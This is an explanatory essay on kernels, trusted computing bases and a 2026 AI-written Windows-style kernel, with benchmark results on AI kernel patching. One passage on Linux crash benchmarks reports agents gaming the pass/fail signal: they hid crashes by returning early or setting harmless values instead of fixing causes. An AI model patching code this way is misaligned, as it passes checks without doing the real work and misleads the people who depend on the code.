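# Can AI write kernels and other code that whole systems depend on?

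## Operating-system kernels, trusted code and coding agents

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It has full control of the machine, and every other program depends on it. By late 2026, coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct code with little human help, had produced several kernels that start up and run. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (2026) describes a small one, patterned on Windows, that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote in about 38 minutes of active work. Most showpieces of AI programming have been web pages and small games, where a user can recover from a mistake by reloading. A mistake in a kernel can expose or destroy everything on the machine. It is now fairly clear that a model can write such code, but much less clear how much we can learn about a model from a kernel that starts up, or what people should know before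 they depend on that kernel.

Machine learning uses the word "kernel" in an unrelated sense, for a routine that runs on a graphics chip (GPU). The rest of this section does not cover GPU kernels.

### What a kernel does

A processor has at least two modes. Kernel mode allows every instruction, including those that control devices and rearrange memory. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks those instructions. A text editor reading a file from disk shows how the kernel uses its extra power.

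The editor cannot operate the disk directly. It puts the details of its request (which file, how many bytes, where in memory they should go) into the processor's registers and executes a special instruction, `ecall` on RISC-V processors or `syscall` on a 64-bit PC. The processor switches to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel set when the machine started. The editor cannot choose that address. If it could, any program could jump into the middle of the kernel and skip the checks at its entry point.

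Memory needs protecting too. Each program uses its own set of addresses, which a page table maps to physical memory. The editor's page table does not include other programs' memory, so the editor cannot read it. Cox, Kaashoek and Morris (2025) explain in *xv6*, their textbook on a small teaching operating system, that RISC-V hardware does not switch page tables when it enters the kernel (chapter *Traps and system calls*). The editor's table must therefore also map the kernel's entry code. Otherwise, the processor would jump to an address that is not mapped to any memory.

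The kernel then checks that the memory the editor named belongs to the editor. Its file-system code works out which disk blocks hold the data, and a driver, the code that operates one device, sends the disk a command. Even a fast drive takes many thousands of processor cycles to respond, so the kernel suspends the editor. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that shares out processor time, loads another program's registers and page table and runs that program.

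When the data has reached memory, the disk controller raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and re-enter the kernel. The kernel marks the editor as ready to run. Later, the scheduler picks the editor, the kernel copies the data to the location the editor specified, and a return instruction puts the processor back in user mode. The editor continues from its next line as though it had called an ordinary function.

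All of this has to work no matter when the interrupt arrives. Suppose it arrives after the kernel has found the data missing but before it has marked the editor as asleep. There is no sleeping program to wake yet, so the wake-up has no effect. The editor then goes to sleep, and nothing ever wakes it. Kernels prevent this with a lock. Without the lock, a kernel can run for days before it hangs, because the interrupt may have to arrive within a span of only a few instructions to cause the failure.

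### The trusted computing base

Security engineers had the idea of code that everything else must rely on before they called it a "trusted computing base". In October 1972 James P. Anderson's company wrote a report for the US Air Force that described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every access to data. The report required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that no access bypass it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. In *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report for the research company MITRE, Nibaldi (1979) used the newer term for all the access-control mechanisms of an operating system, meaning a security kernel plus the privileged services around it.

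Designers had hoped that once someone proved the kernel secure, no other software, including those services, would matter to security. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) used the example of a printer queue to explain why this failed on military systems. The program that prints everyone's files must be able to read the most secret ones, so it runs at the highest classification. It must also delete each file after printing, but the kernel's rules forbid a highly classified program to alter anything less classified. Designers got round this by exempting the program from the rule. Security then depends on the exempted program as well, so Rushby concluded that a proof has to cover the kernel and all such programs together. Rushby proposed that the kernel do less. It would keep components as separate as if each had its own machine, and leave security policy to small components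 that people can check one at a time.

The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, made the term "trusted computing base" official. They define it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system's hardware, firmware and software that together enforce its security policy. They also call for designers to keep this base as simple as its job allows, since confidence in it falls as code is added. The department published the criteria in 1983 and updated them in 1985. According to Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, it cancelled them in 2002. The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced them.

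The term "trusted computing base" (TCB) remained in use longer than the book, with a looser meaning that also fits systems with no military policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the TCB as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. If something outside the TCB breaks, the system may wrongly refuse access, but it must not wrongly grant it.

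Code is "trusted" here if the system depends on it, whether or not the code is reliable, so a kernel full of bugs is still part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

### Where the boundary falls

Linux, Windows and macOS have monolithic kernels, in which the file system, the network code and most drivers run together in kernel mode. Code in kernel mode can bypass any protection, so all of it belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB) of every program on the machine. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) describes a bug in a Linux driver for wireless USB devices. A subtraction in the driver could give a negative result, which a copying routine then treated as an enormous length. An attacker could use one crafted network packet to crash the kernel, or perhaps to run code with the kernel's full privileges. The bug put the text editor's files at risk even though the editor doesn't use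 wireless USB.

A microkernel keeps only the basic mechanisms in kernel mode, chiefly those that isolate programs from each other and pass messages between them. Drivers and file systems run as separate programs in user mode. The same faulty subtraction would then give the attacker control of only the driver and the few things it can access. The editor still depends on the file server that fetches its files, so that server stays in the editor's TCB, but the wireless driver does not. A read takes four mode switches and two switches between programs, compared with two mode switches in a monolithic kernel. However, Biggs and colleagues put a round trip on the fast L4 family of microkernels at only 500 to 800 cycles, a fraction of a microsecond.

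Moving a driver into user mode does not always remove it from the TCB, because many devices write to memory directly, without going through the processor. Some machines have an IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach. *NOVA* (Steinberg and Kauer, 2010) points out that on a machine without one, people have to trust every driver that uses direct memory access, even if it runs in user mode.

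A hypervisor sits one level below the kernel. It runs several operating systems on one machine and isolates their kernels from each other, much as a kernel isolates programs. The amount of code these guests must trust depends heavily on the design. Xen puts its drivers in a privileged virtual machine that runs Linux, which becomes part of the TCB of every guest that relies on it. KVM turns the Linux kernel into the hypervisor. Steinberg and Kauer built NOVA to reduce the amount of trusted code. It has about 9,000 lines in the most privileged layer and about 36,000 in all. Each guest has a separate monitor program, so a guest that breaks its monitor harms only itself.

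Whether code belongs to a trusted computing base (TCB) depends on the property being protected. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, is an example. According to Android's *Security* page, roughly 10,000 lines of code keep a guest's memory private and unaltered even if an attacker takes over the phone's main Linux kernel. But that kernel still controls when the guest runs, so the attacker could keep the guest from ever running. The Linux kernel is therefore outside the guest's TCB for secrecy and integrity but inside it for availability.

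### Why a smaller base is easier to trust

In June 2026, the Linux blogger sk ran several line-counting tools on a development version of Linux and found about 32.4 million lines of code, or 42.6 million with comments and blank lines (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). Heiser (2026) counts 10,000 to 12,000 lines in the seL4 microkernel (*seL4*).

The comparison somewhat favors seL4, which does far less than Linux and leaves the missing services to run elsewhere. Also, no single machine runs all of Linux. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the code is drivers. Many of them load only when the matching hardware is present. AMD's graphics driver alone accounts for about 6.35 million lines, many of them generated lists of hardware registers. Still, the gap is around three orders of magnitude, too large for any plausible adjustment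 to close.

Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, the whole Linux source would contain 32,000 to 97,000 bugs, and an unverified kernel of seL4's size would contain 10 to 36. These figures are crude, since a list of register addresses is less prone to bugs than a scheduler, but they explain why size worries people. Size also limits what anyone can check. A small team can read 10,000 lines closely. Heiser writes that the effort of a mathematical proof grows with the square of the size of the specification, the exact statement of what the program must do. seL4's developers were able to prove that its code meets its specification because the kernel is small.

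Biggs and colleagues took all 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities on record in late 2017 and judged how severe each would be in a system with the same features built on a microkernel. They concluded that 96% would no longer be critical. They estimated that an ordinary microkernel would eliminate 29% outright and a verified one 40%. The direction of the result is easier to accept than the percentages, because the system was hypothetical, the scores were the researchers' own judgements, and they assumed applications designed to make full use of the microkernel's isolation. One of the researchers, Heiser, also helped create seL4, a verified microkernel.

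### From power-on to a running kernel

When developers say that a kernel boots, they mean that it has come through most of a sequence like this one:

1. The processor starts running firmware, a program stored on the main board, which prepares the memory and looks for a system to load.
2. A bootloader copies the kernel into memory and jumps to its first instruction.
3. The kernel sets up the tables that direct the processor when an error, an interrupt or a system call occurs. An error before this point often resets the machine without any message.
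4. The kernel takes stock of physical memory, builds page tables and starts the allocator that supplies memory to its other parts.
5. The timer and the scheduler start, and the kernel can now switch between tasks.
6. Drivers and other services start.
7. The kernel creates the first user program and switches to user mode to run it.

The order of the steps varies, and so does the split of work between the kernel and user programs. seL4, for example, hands all free memory to its first user program, which manages it from then on. People commonly say a kernel has booted once its own parts are running, around step six. The 38-minute kernel had got that far but had no user mode. A kernel can't be used to run other software until it has also passed step seven.

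Developers do most of this work on an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and usually choose QEMU. The instructions that MIT (2025) supplies with the xv6 source call for QEMU and a RISC-V toolchain (the compiler, assembler and linker that turn source code into something the machine can run). Once both are installed, the command `make qemu` runs the kernel, which prints its messages as plain text through an emulated serial port. A crash damages nothing and takes only a few seconds to recover from.

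Testing in an emulator can miss some bugs, and the choice of programming language affects which of them can occur. Most kernels are written in C, which allows memory-safety errors such as writing past the end of an array or using memory that the program has already released. In a user program, the page table confines the damage, but in a monolithic kernel a stray write can overwrite almost anything. Rust, a newer language, prevents these errors except in blocks that the programmer marks "unsafe", which a kernel needs in order to write to hardware registers and build page tables. Linux has begun to include Rust, but the June 2026 count found only about 114,000 lines of it, roughly a third of one percent of the code.

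Undefined behaviour is a related problem. The C language doesn't define what happens after certain errors, and compilers may assume that those errors never occur. For example, a programmer may guard against overflow by testing whether `x + 1` is smaller than `x`. Signed integer overflow is undefined in C, so a compiler may assume the test is always false and delete it. The code then works in a debug build but fails in the optimised one. Unsafe Rust also has undefined behaviour, and *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* quotes the model's warning that QEMU "happily executes" it.

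### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text. A coding agent combines a language model with a program that carries out some of that text as actions, typically writing or editing a file or running a command. The program feeds the result back to the model as text, and the model produces the next action. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished, a person stops it, or it reaches a limit.

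In one turn of the loop for a kernel, the agent might write the memory manager, compile it, fix a line the compiler rejects, and compile again. It might then start the kernel in QEMU, see that the serial output stops after the third message, add more messages to narrow down the fault, and run the kernel again. In the 38-minute project, a test run passed 11 of 12 checks. The model traced the failure to a variable that several threads shared and gave each thread its own copy, and the next run passed all 12.

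Kernels suit this way of working better than one might expect, because the emulator lets the agent run a whole computer as a command with text output. But the loop can correct only problems that show up in that output, such as a compiler error or a silent serial port. The output would not reveal the lost wake-up in the file-reading example unless a run happened to hit those few instructions at the wrong moment.

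## What separates load-bearing code from front-end and toy code

Matt Suiche, the security researcher who had Claude Fable 5 write a Windows-style kernel, contrasted the result with the usual AI demonstrations in June 2026. According to *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, most of those are toys, such as a to-do app or a browser game made with the graphics library three.js, whereas a kernel is code that everything else has to trust. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche concludes that models can write "the load-bearing code, not just the front end" (the part of an application that people see and click on).

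The contrast between load-bearing code and front-end or toy code mixes difficulty with dependence. Difficulty is how likely a competent author is to get the code wrong and how likely anyone is to notice, and it affects what the code shows about its author. Dependence is how much other software and how many people rely on the code being right, and it affects how much checking the code needs before anyone uses it. "Load-bearing" properly refers only to dependence, so load-bearing code can be easy to write. Plenty of code is high on one property and low on the other, but this is easy to miss with examples like the Linux scheduler, which is high on both, and a three.js game, which is low on both.

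### Why kernel code is hard to get right

Some of the best evidence on difficulty comes from Linux. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,946 bugs that developers had fixed after reports from syzbot, a Google system that continuously feeds generated system calls to Linux.

If a script on a web page hits an error, the browser stops that script, prints a message with a line number, and usually leaves the rest of the page working. If the whole tab crashes, the operating system cleans up after it. A kernel has nothing underneath it to clean up after a crash, so it has to supply its own error handler. That handler needs a working stack and page table, which the error may have destroyed. If a PC's processor can't start the handler, it tries a last-resort one, and if that fails too, the machine resets.

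Shared data is another source of errors. A web page's scripts normally run one at a time, so a function can read a value and then change it without another script changing it in between. A kernel runs on every processor core at once. If two cores each need a page of memory, both can read the front of the list of free pages and find page 7 before either has removed it. Two programs are then given the same memory and overwrite each other's data.

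A lock on the list prevents this, but locks can cause bugs of their own. Bai and colleagues describe a case in io_uring, a Linux feature for fast input and output. The normal path took one lock and then a second, while a path that reported status took them in the opposite order. Each path looks correct when read alone, but if both run at once, each can take its first lock and then wait forever for the one the other path holds. Concurrency bugs are also harder to reproduce than other bugs. In the Linux data, 44.7% had no program that could trigger them again, compared with 22.4% of the rest.

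Hardware also tolerates far fewer mistakes than a browser, which will display a page even if many of its closing tags are missing. On a 64-bit PC, a page-table entry is a 64-bit number in which bit 0 marks a page as present, bit 1 allows writing and bit 2 allows access from user mode. The processor's fast system-call instructions require three consecutive entries in another table, in this order: 32-bit user code, user data and 64-bit user code. A mistake in the order tends to show up quickly because the first return to user mode goes wrong, but a mistake in bit 2 may go unnoticed. If a kernel sets that bit on the entries for its own memory, and has not turned on the processor's extra protections, every program runs as before but can now read the kernel's data.

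So a serious fault can be silent or look minor. In 26.5% of the syzbot reports, the symptom looked mild, such as a warning or a hang, and about one in nine of the fixes for those reports changed code that matters for memory safety. Even when a fault causes a crash, the defect may be in a different part of the kernel. Linux crashed in one case while reading the options for mounting a disk, but the defect was two subsystems away, in the layer that connects security modules. About a tenth of fixes were outside the directory where the crash occurred, and those bugs took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the others. By contrast, the first person to open a web page can see that a button is in the wrong place.

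Finally, attackers can choose the kernel's input, because any program can make a system call with any arguments. Suppose a program passes the address of a record that begins with its own length. The kernel reads the length, finds an acceptable 16 bytes, and goes back to copy the record. Before it does, another thread in the program changes the length to 16 million. If the kernel reads the length again, it copies far past the end of its buffer. Programmers can prevent this by having the kernel read the length once and keep that value, which is easy if they have thought of the attack. A script in a web page mostly handles input from the person using the page, who gains little by attacking their own browser tab. But the server behind the page does face attackers, as does any program that strangers can reach.

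### Why kernel code may suit a model

A kernel is arguably an easier target for a model than a good web page. Processor makers publish manuals that define every bit, and public standards describe the system calls. The source code of Linux and many teaching kernels has been open for decades, though a model may have memorised parts of it, so a successful boot may partly reflect recall. The goal is also clear, because the kernel either prints the expected message or it doesn't.

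*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. To find difficult tasks, the researchers collected 958 assignments from 108 computer science courses, on subjects including operating systems, and gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex did well on most of them, so the researchers removed the easy ones, along with others that were hard to grade consistently. A small teaching kernel resembles this kind of coursework.

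No document defines a good interface the way a processor manual defines how a processor behaves. A test can confirm that a button submits a form, but not that people find the page clear or pleasant. Benchmarks therefore use substitutes for human judgment. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), for example, grades web tasks with a mix of fixed rules, agents and a model that can look at images.

Taste also matters in the code itself. Snorkel AI (2026) runs a benchmark that reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which adds a judge's view of taste and some design preferences. In early July, GPT-5.5 led Claude Fable 5 on basic solves, 56.8% to 46.5%, but Fable 5 led on tasteful solves, 29.1% to 15.9%. By the end of the month, three newer or retested models were tied at 33 tasteful solves each, but only 13 tasks were common to all three. These results partly weaken the case for kernels, because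 kernel maintainers also have views on design that a clear pass or fail signal doesn't capture.

*RealEmbedBench* (2026), a benchmark of software for embedded devices, points out that application developers often face more complicated business logic than driver developers do.

All this is fairly persuasive for a small, new kernel but much less so for a change to Linux, because the manuals and standards describe only the kernel's interfaces with the hardware and other programs. The code inside the kernel follows rules about the order in which to take locks, which part must free an object, and when code may sleep. Bai and colleagues note that no test suite contains these rules. Human developers get them wrong too. At least 4.1% of the fixes in the Linux data repaired another fix in the same data.

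The rules also connect distant parts of the system. *OSFoundry* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to memory allocation that can affect how the kernel creates processes and handles page faults. The paper's tool has agents write down the relevant rules as a specification before they edit the code. On 11 recent Linux bugs, it was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex running GPT-5.5, though the sample is small and the researchers were testing their own tool. The result still fits the idea that much of the difficulty comes from rules that developers never wrote down.

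### What the 2026 benchmarks compare

It is hard to find a 2026 benchmark that scores the same models on low-level code and application code under the same conditions. *LongCLI-Bench* comes close, with 20 long tasks across six fields, including systems programming and web development. The best agents passed 16.7% of the tasks, but Feng and colleagues give no scores by field. FrontierSWE's categories don't separate the two kinds of code either, because they sort its 34 tasks by the kind of work, such as implementation or performance, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*.

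The remaining evidence comes from separate benchmarks with different rules. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 534 Linux bugs, each with a crash report and a program that triggers the crash. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the models compared. Its patches stopped 74% of the crashes, but another model, acting as a judge, found only about 20% of the patches equivalent to the developers' fixes. A bug can have more than one good fix, so the share of valid patches lies somewhere between these figures. Some of the bad patches made the function return before it reached the faulty code, and others set a variable to a harmless value without fixing the cause.

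The same researchers also tested how much the pass or fail signal helps. When an agent running Gemini 3 Pro could compile its patches and run them against the crash, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of equivalent patches stayed at about 15%. Much of the gain seems to have come from hiding the symptom, which would weaken the claim that kernels offer models a clear signal to learn from. The signal was also slow, with each test of a patch that compiled taking about 20 minutes. By comparison, Suiche reports that the small Windows-style kernel booted in about eight seconds.

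Bai and colleagues set a harder test, using 80 crashes for which the developers' first fix had needed revision. An agent running Claude Fable 5 fixed three, one running Codex 5.6 fixed four, and the best method fixed five. The agents could not compile or run their patches, so they lacked the feedback that makes a coding agent useful. That restriction and the choice of especially difficult bugs probably explain much of the gap between these results and the 74%.

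Scores on web applications are also low. *SaaSBench* (2026) has 30 tasks based on business software, typically with a web interface, a database and a system of user permissions. Using the OpenHands agent framework, GPT-5.4 scored 7.44% and Kimi K2.6 scored 8.36%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the ones for Linux bugs, because the tasks and the scoring have almost nothing in common. Most of the models are also some way behind the best of late 2026. But the results are evidence against the idea that web code is easy for models in general. Difficulty seems to depend more on how many requirements have to fit together than on how close the code is to the hardware, so a toy kernel may be easy for largely the same reason as a toy web page.

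### Where difficulty and dependence come apart

A hobby kernel that nobody uses is difficult in most of the ways described above, but nothing depends on it. Although it is the trusted computing base (TCB) of its own system, a flaw exposes no one's data if no one has stored any there. Such flaws could come to matter without any change to the code. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* suggests using the AI-written kernel as a sandbox for studying Windows drivers. If someone used it to contain hostile drivers, their safety would depend on the kernel's flaws not being exploitable.

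A web form that sets a drug dose is the reverse. Suppose the form multiplies a patient's weight by 5 milligrams per kilogram, so a 70-kilogram patient should get 350 milligrams. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds, 154, and the code treats it as kilograms, the form gives 770 milligrams. This front-end code is a single multiplication that involves no shared memory or hardware registers and never crashes. A model could easily write it, but a patient's life may depend on it. The form needs clearly stated units, a limit that rejects implausible doses, and a review by someone who knows the drug.

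The third case is a real incident from 19 July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines around the world, by Suiche's figure. The company's product includes a driver that runs in kernel mode and checks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends the driver data files with new patterns to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. In February, the company had added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the driver's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the tests and the early data files all had a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so the driver never tried to read the missing value. The file sent on 19 July had a real pattern in that field. A program that checks new files approved it because that program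 was also written for 21 values. The driver then tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. The code didn't check the list's length, so the driver read past the end and picked up a meaningless address.

The crash data in Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) show that the driver checked that the address was not zero before using it. The meaningless address passed that test, and reading from it crashed the machine. A staged rollout could have stopped the update after the first crashes, but CrowdStrike had none for these files. The company added the missing length check six days later.

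Suiche's *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* calls a driver a "leaf component" that plugs into a kernel someone else wrote, and says the kernel remains the TCB. This is reasonable as a claim about difficulty, since a driver's author doesn't have to design a scheduler or a memory manager. But it is wrong about dependence when the driver runs in kernel mode. CrowdStrike's driver could stop every program on the machine, so it was part of the TCB of all of them. Microsoft likewise says that kernel-level code can't fail and restart like an ordinary application. Suiche's follow-up essay blames the whole outage on one faulty driver, which is hard to reconcile with calling drivers leaves.

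Suiche thinks drivers now need a memory-safe language because of the outage. Rust would have prevented the bad read, but it usually handles an out-of-range index by stopping the program with a "panic", and a panic in kernel mode can also halt the machine. The driver would still have needed a safe way to continue without the missing value.

The machines in this case depended on a data file as well as the driver's code. The file held search patterns, and CrowdStrike describes it as configuration data rather than code. CrowdStrike's drivers go through Microsoft's certification tests, but only with the data files that exist at the time, so the July file reached customers without going through those tests.

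A driver can come closer to being a leaf, meaning code that nothing else depends on, if it runs in user mode, where the kernel can contain a crash. Microsoft has moved some of its own complex code out of the kernel for this reason, including the code that reads font files. Security companies have reasons to keep their drivers in the kernel, where they can load early and are harder for malware to disable. Suiche proposes rewriting old C code in drivers before the kernel because drivers are lower risk. That may be the right order for difficulty, but a kernel-mode driver on millions of machines needs as much checking as the kernel itself.

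## The Windows-style kernel Claude Fable 5 wrote in 38 minutes

In June 2026, Matt Suiche gave a coding agent a one-line instruction to write a compatible, modern and well-commented version of `ntoskrnl`, the Windows kernel, in Rust. Claude Fable 5 began with an empty directory at 13:35. By 14:13 it had produced `ntoskrnl-rs`, about 5,100 lines of Rust in 27 files, which started up in the QEMU emulator and passed its own tests. Over the next eight days, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, extended the kernel until it could run some of Microsoft's own programs.

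Nearly all the evidence comes from Suiche. The main account is *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, and Suiche replied to readers in a second post four days later. An AI apparently narrates both posts, calling Suiche "my human". The posts quote only parts of the session's log, so readers can check the 38-minute story mainly by comparing the posts with each other and with public documentation. The comparison turns up several mistakes, but none gives much reason to doubt that the kernel booted. Anyone can now run a later version in a browser.

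### From an empty directory to a first boot

Fable 5 started by writing itself a list of seven tasks, in an order that put each part after the parts it depends on. The division into parts copies the one in Windows:

1. Set up the project, with one package for the kernel and one for the code that starts it.
2. Write the basic types that everything else uses, such as error codes, linked lists, text strings and simple locks.
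3. Write the code closest to the processor: its tables, the timer, and the handlers for errors and interrupts.
4. Write the memory manager, with a record of every page of physical memory, the page tables and an allocator.
5. Write the scheduler and the threads it switches between (a thread is one running sequence of instructions), along with "deferred procedure calls", which let an interrupt handler put off work that isn't urgent.
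6. Write the parts that manage objects, processes, and input and output.
7. Boot the kernel in QEMU and run the self-tests.

The model worked through the list in order. It had written the interrupt handlers by 13:46 and the scheduler by 13:51, and it first booted the kernel at 14:10. Suiche counts 110 tool calls (actions the agent took), although the breakdown adds up to 108. The model wrote a whole file in 45 of them and edited one in only 18, so it rarely went back to change its work. Another 25 were shell commands, and the rest updated the task list.

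On that first boot the kernel ran 14 self-tests and passed them all. Most of the tests Suiche lists try one ordinary use of a single part. One checks that the allocator can supply memory, and another that the "null" device, which discards its input, accepts every byte written to it. A third checks that a thread sleeps for at least the requested time, so going by that description, a thread that slept ten times too long would also pass.

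The kernel had no user mode and no way to load a program from outside. Its threads and scheduler existed only to run the self-tests. According to a comment in the code, the kernel did not yet use `swapgs`, an instruction that gives a kernel access to its own data when a user program calls it, because there was no user mode. The kernel had not run on real hardware either. The Windows kernel has millions of lines, and Suiche accepts that "an NT kernel in 38 minutes" is true only of a small core, not of Windows (NT is the family of systems that includes current Windows).

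### Acknowledging an interrupt before switching threads

At 13:57, Fable corrected the order of two steps in the interrupt code. The mistake could have frozen the machine.

Each processor core has an interrupt controller, which passes on signals from the timer and from devices. When the controller delivers a timer interrupt, it marks that interrupt as in service and holds back any others of equal or lower priority. The kernel acknowledges the interrupt by writing to the controller's end-of-interrupt register, which clears the mark.

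Suppose the timer interrupts thread A, and the scheduler decides to switch to thread B. The interrupt handler was running in A's context, so its remaining steps wait until A runs again. If the handler hasn't yet acknowledged the interrupt, B runs with the timer interrupt still marked as in service. No more timer interrupts arrive, so the kernel can no longer take the processor back from B. If B never gives up the processor voluntarily, A never resumes and the handler never acknowledges the interrupt.

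This bug can stay hidden for a long time. If B had also lost the processor to a timer interrupt earlier, it resumes partway through the same handler and runs the acknowledgement left over from that interrupt, which clears the mark and lets the system continue normally. The system freezes only if B is new or had paused by choice to wait for something, and B then keeps the processor.

The fix is to acknowledge the interrupt before switching threads. *User:Johnburger/Demo/Ints/Timer*, a demonstration on a wiki for operating system developers, uses this order with an older type of controller, so the pattern was publicly available. gem5's *[PATCH] x86_64*, in a copy of the Linux source kept by a processor-simulation project, corrects a related fault in Linux. A kernel starting up after a crash acknowledged a timer interrupt to the wrong controller, and the timer locked up.

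Suiche gives two different accounts of how Fable found its mistake. In *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, the model notices the problem while writing the code. In the second post, Suiche credits a host test, which runs parts of the kernel as an ordinary program on the developer's computer. The first account seems more likely. An ordinary program cannot operate the interrupt controller. Suiche says the tests used imitation hardware for interrupt priorities and the scheduler, but doesn't mention acknowledgements. The only failed host test in the first post also had a different cause. If Fable had missed the mistake while writing the code, its tests might well have passed.

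### The selector layout

Fable also had to arrange the three consecutive entries in the global descriptor table that the processor's fast system-call instructions require. Code and data entries in this table take up 8 bytes each. The kernel refers to an entry by a number called a selector, which is essentially the entry's distance in bytes from the start of the table. Programmers write selectors in hexadecimal, so 0x20 means 32 bytes from the start, where the fifth entry begins.

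After a system call, the kernel returns to the user program with an instruction called SYSRET. The kernel doesn't give SYSRET the selectors for the user program. At startup it stores one base number in a special register, and the processor calculates the selectors from that. *SYSRET*, a reference page for the instruction, gives the rules, which work out as follows for a base of 0x20:

| Table entry | Rule | Position | Selector that SYSRET loads |
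|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit user code | base | 0x20 | 0x23 |
| User data | base + 8 | 0x28 | 0x2B |
| 64-bit user code | base + 16 | 0x30 | 0x33 |

The selectors in the last column are 3 higher because the processor sets the two lowest bits to mark user mode.

Suppose a programmer swaps the last two entries, putting 64-bit code at 0x28 and data at 0x30. That looks just as tidy. SYSRET still loads 0x33 as the code selector, and the program runs at first because SYSRET sets the code segment's properties from fixed values without reading the table. But when an interrupt stops the program, the instruction that returns from it does read the table. The processor then raises an error because the selected entry is for data, not code.

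Fable used the same layout as Windows. It explained the required order in a comment and added that this would make system calls easy to support later. No self-test could check the order, because the kernel had no user programs to return to.

### Chevalier's questions about tokens and boots

The first post drew a lot of doubt. Maxime Chevalier asked whether Fable 5 could output enough tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes) in 38 minutes to write an NT kernel, and how many times anyone could compile and boot a kernel in that time.

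Suiche reports that Fable produced about 407,000 output tokens in total, "almost all of it code". That averages about 178 tokens a second over the 38 minutes, or about 133 over all 51 minutes of Fable's active work, which included a 13-minute session later that day.

A line of Rust usually takes something like 10 to 20 tokens, so the 5,100 lines of finished code would account for 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. That is at most a quarter of the 407,000 total, so "almost all of it code" cannot be right. Hidden reasoning probably explains much of the rest. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company bills a model's reasoning as output tokens even when it doesn't return the text, and users can't turn reasoning off on Fable 5. Suiche's figures include 59 blocks of reasoning, all of which came back empty.

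The total may be wrong as well. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* lists the model's speed on Anthropic's service as 72.6 tokens a second. At that speed, Fable would have produced about 165,000 tokens in 38 minutes or 222,000 in 51, far below 407,000. The service may have been faster that day, or the tokens may have been miscounted. Anthropic warns developers that several messages from one response can repeat the same usage figures, and that the output counts on individual messages are only placeholders. Suiche doesn't explain how the total in the posts was calculated, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

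None of this weakens the 38-minute claim much. Even at 72.6 tokens a second, the model could write 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of code in roughly 12 to 23 minutes, which leaves some time for reasoning and running commands. So the answer to Chevalier's first question is yes, for a kernel of this size.

On the second question, Suiche replies that a boot takes about eight seconds, so even a dozen boots would take less than two minutes. Suiche doesn't give a compile time, but it is probably short for such a small program. Suiche also argues that Fable didn't need many attempts, because it had caught two hard concurrency bugs with host tests and then "booted once".

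Fable must have booted the kernel at least twice, because its closing summary in the first post lists passing self-tests for both the debug build and the optimised release build. Suiche seems to mean that the first boot succeeded. Suiche's broader point, that Fable did not need hundreds of rounds of trial and error, is believable because its 25 shell commands had to cover the builds, tests and boots in both sessions.

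The claim about two hard bugs is weaker. One is the interrupt mistake, which a host test probably didn't catch. The other caused the failure in the run that passed 11 of 12 checks, but it wasn't in the kernel.

Windows gives each processor core an "interrupt request level". While the level is high, less urgent interrupts have to wait. On a 64-bit PC, each core holds its level in a register called CR8. An ordinary program isn't allowed to use CR8, so Fable's host tests imitated it with a variable, which all the threads shared until Fable gave each its own copy. Rust normally runs several tests at once on different threads, so one test could have raised the level while another needed it to be low. The code that ran in QEMU used the real register and did not have the problem. According to the second post, fast tests caught two kernel bugs. This one was in the test code, so only the other was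 a kernel bug, and Fable probably found it some other way.

In the 13-minute session, which began at 17:46, Fable fixed another bug outside the kernel, in the script that boots it. The script had started to fail with no output. It ran QEMU through `timeout`, a command that stops a program after a set time, here 60 seconds. `timeout` had put QEMU in the background, and QEMU then tried to change the terminal's settings. The operating system suspends background programs that do this, so QEMU froze before printing anything and `timeout` eventually killed it. This happened only in an interactive terminal, so Fable reproduced those conditions with a tool that imitates one, then repaired the script. This is good debugging, and anyone who knows how Unix terminals work can follow the explanation step by step.

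### Eight days on Claude Opus 4.8

The rest of the work took Claude Opus 4.8 about eight days and 7,491 turns, compared with 197 turns for Fable. A turn in Fable's figures is one message, one tool call or one block of reasoning. Opus wrote about 7,400 lines in new files and made about 1,290 edits.

By these figures, Fable wrote about 40% of the code in new files in 3% of the turns. Suiche takes this as a sign of how much Fable does per turn. But the two jobs were very different. Fable wrote both the kernel and its tests, so it could change either to fit the other. Opus had to make the kernel work with programs Microsoft had already compiled, and if one crashed, Opus could change only the kernel.

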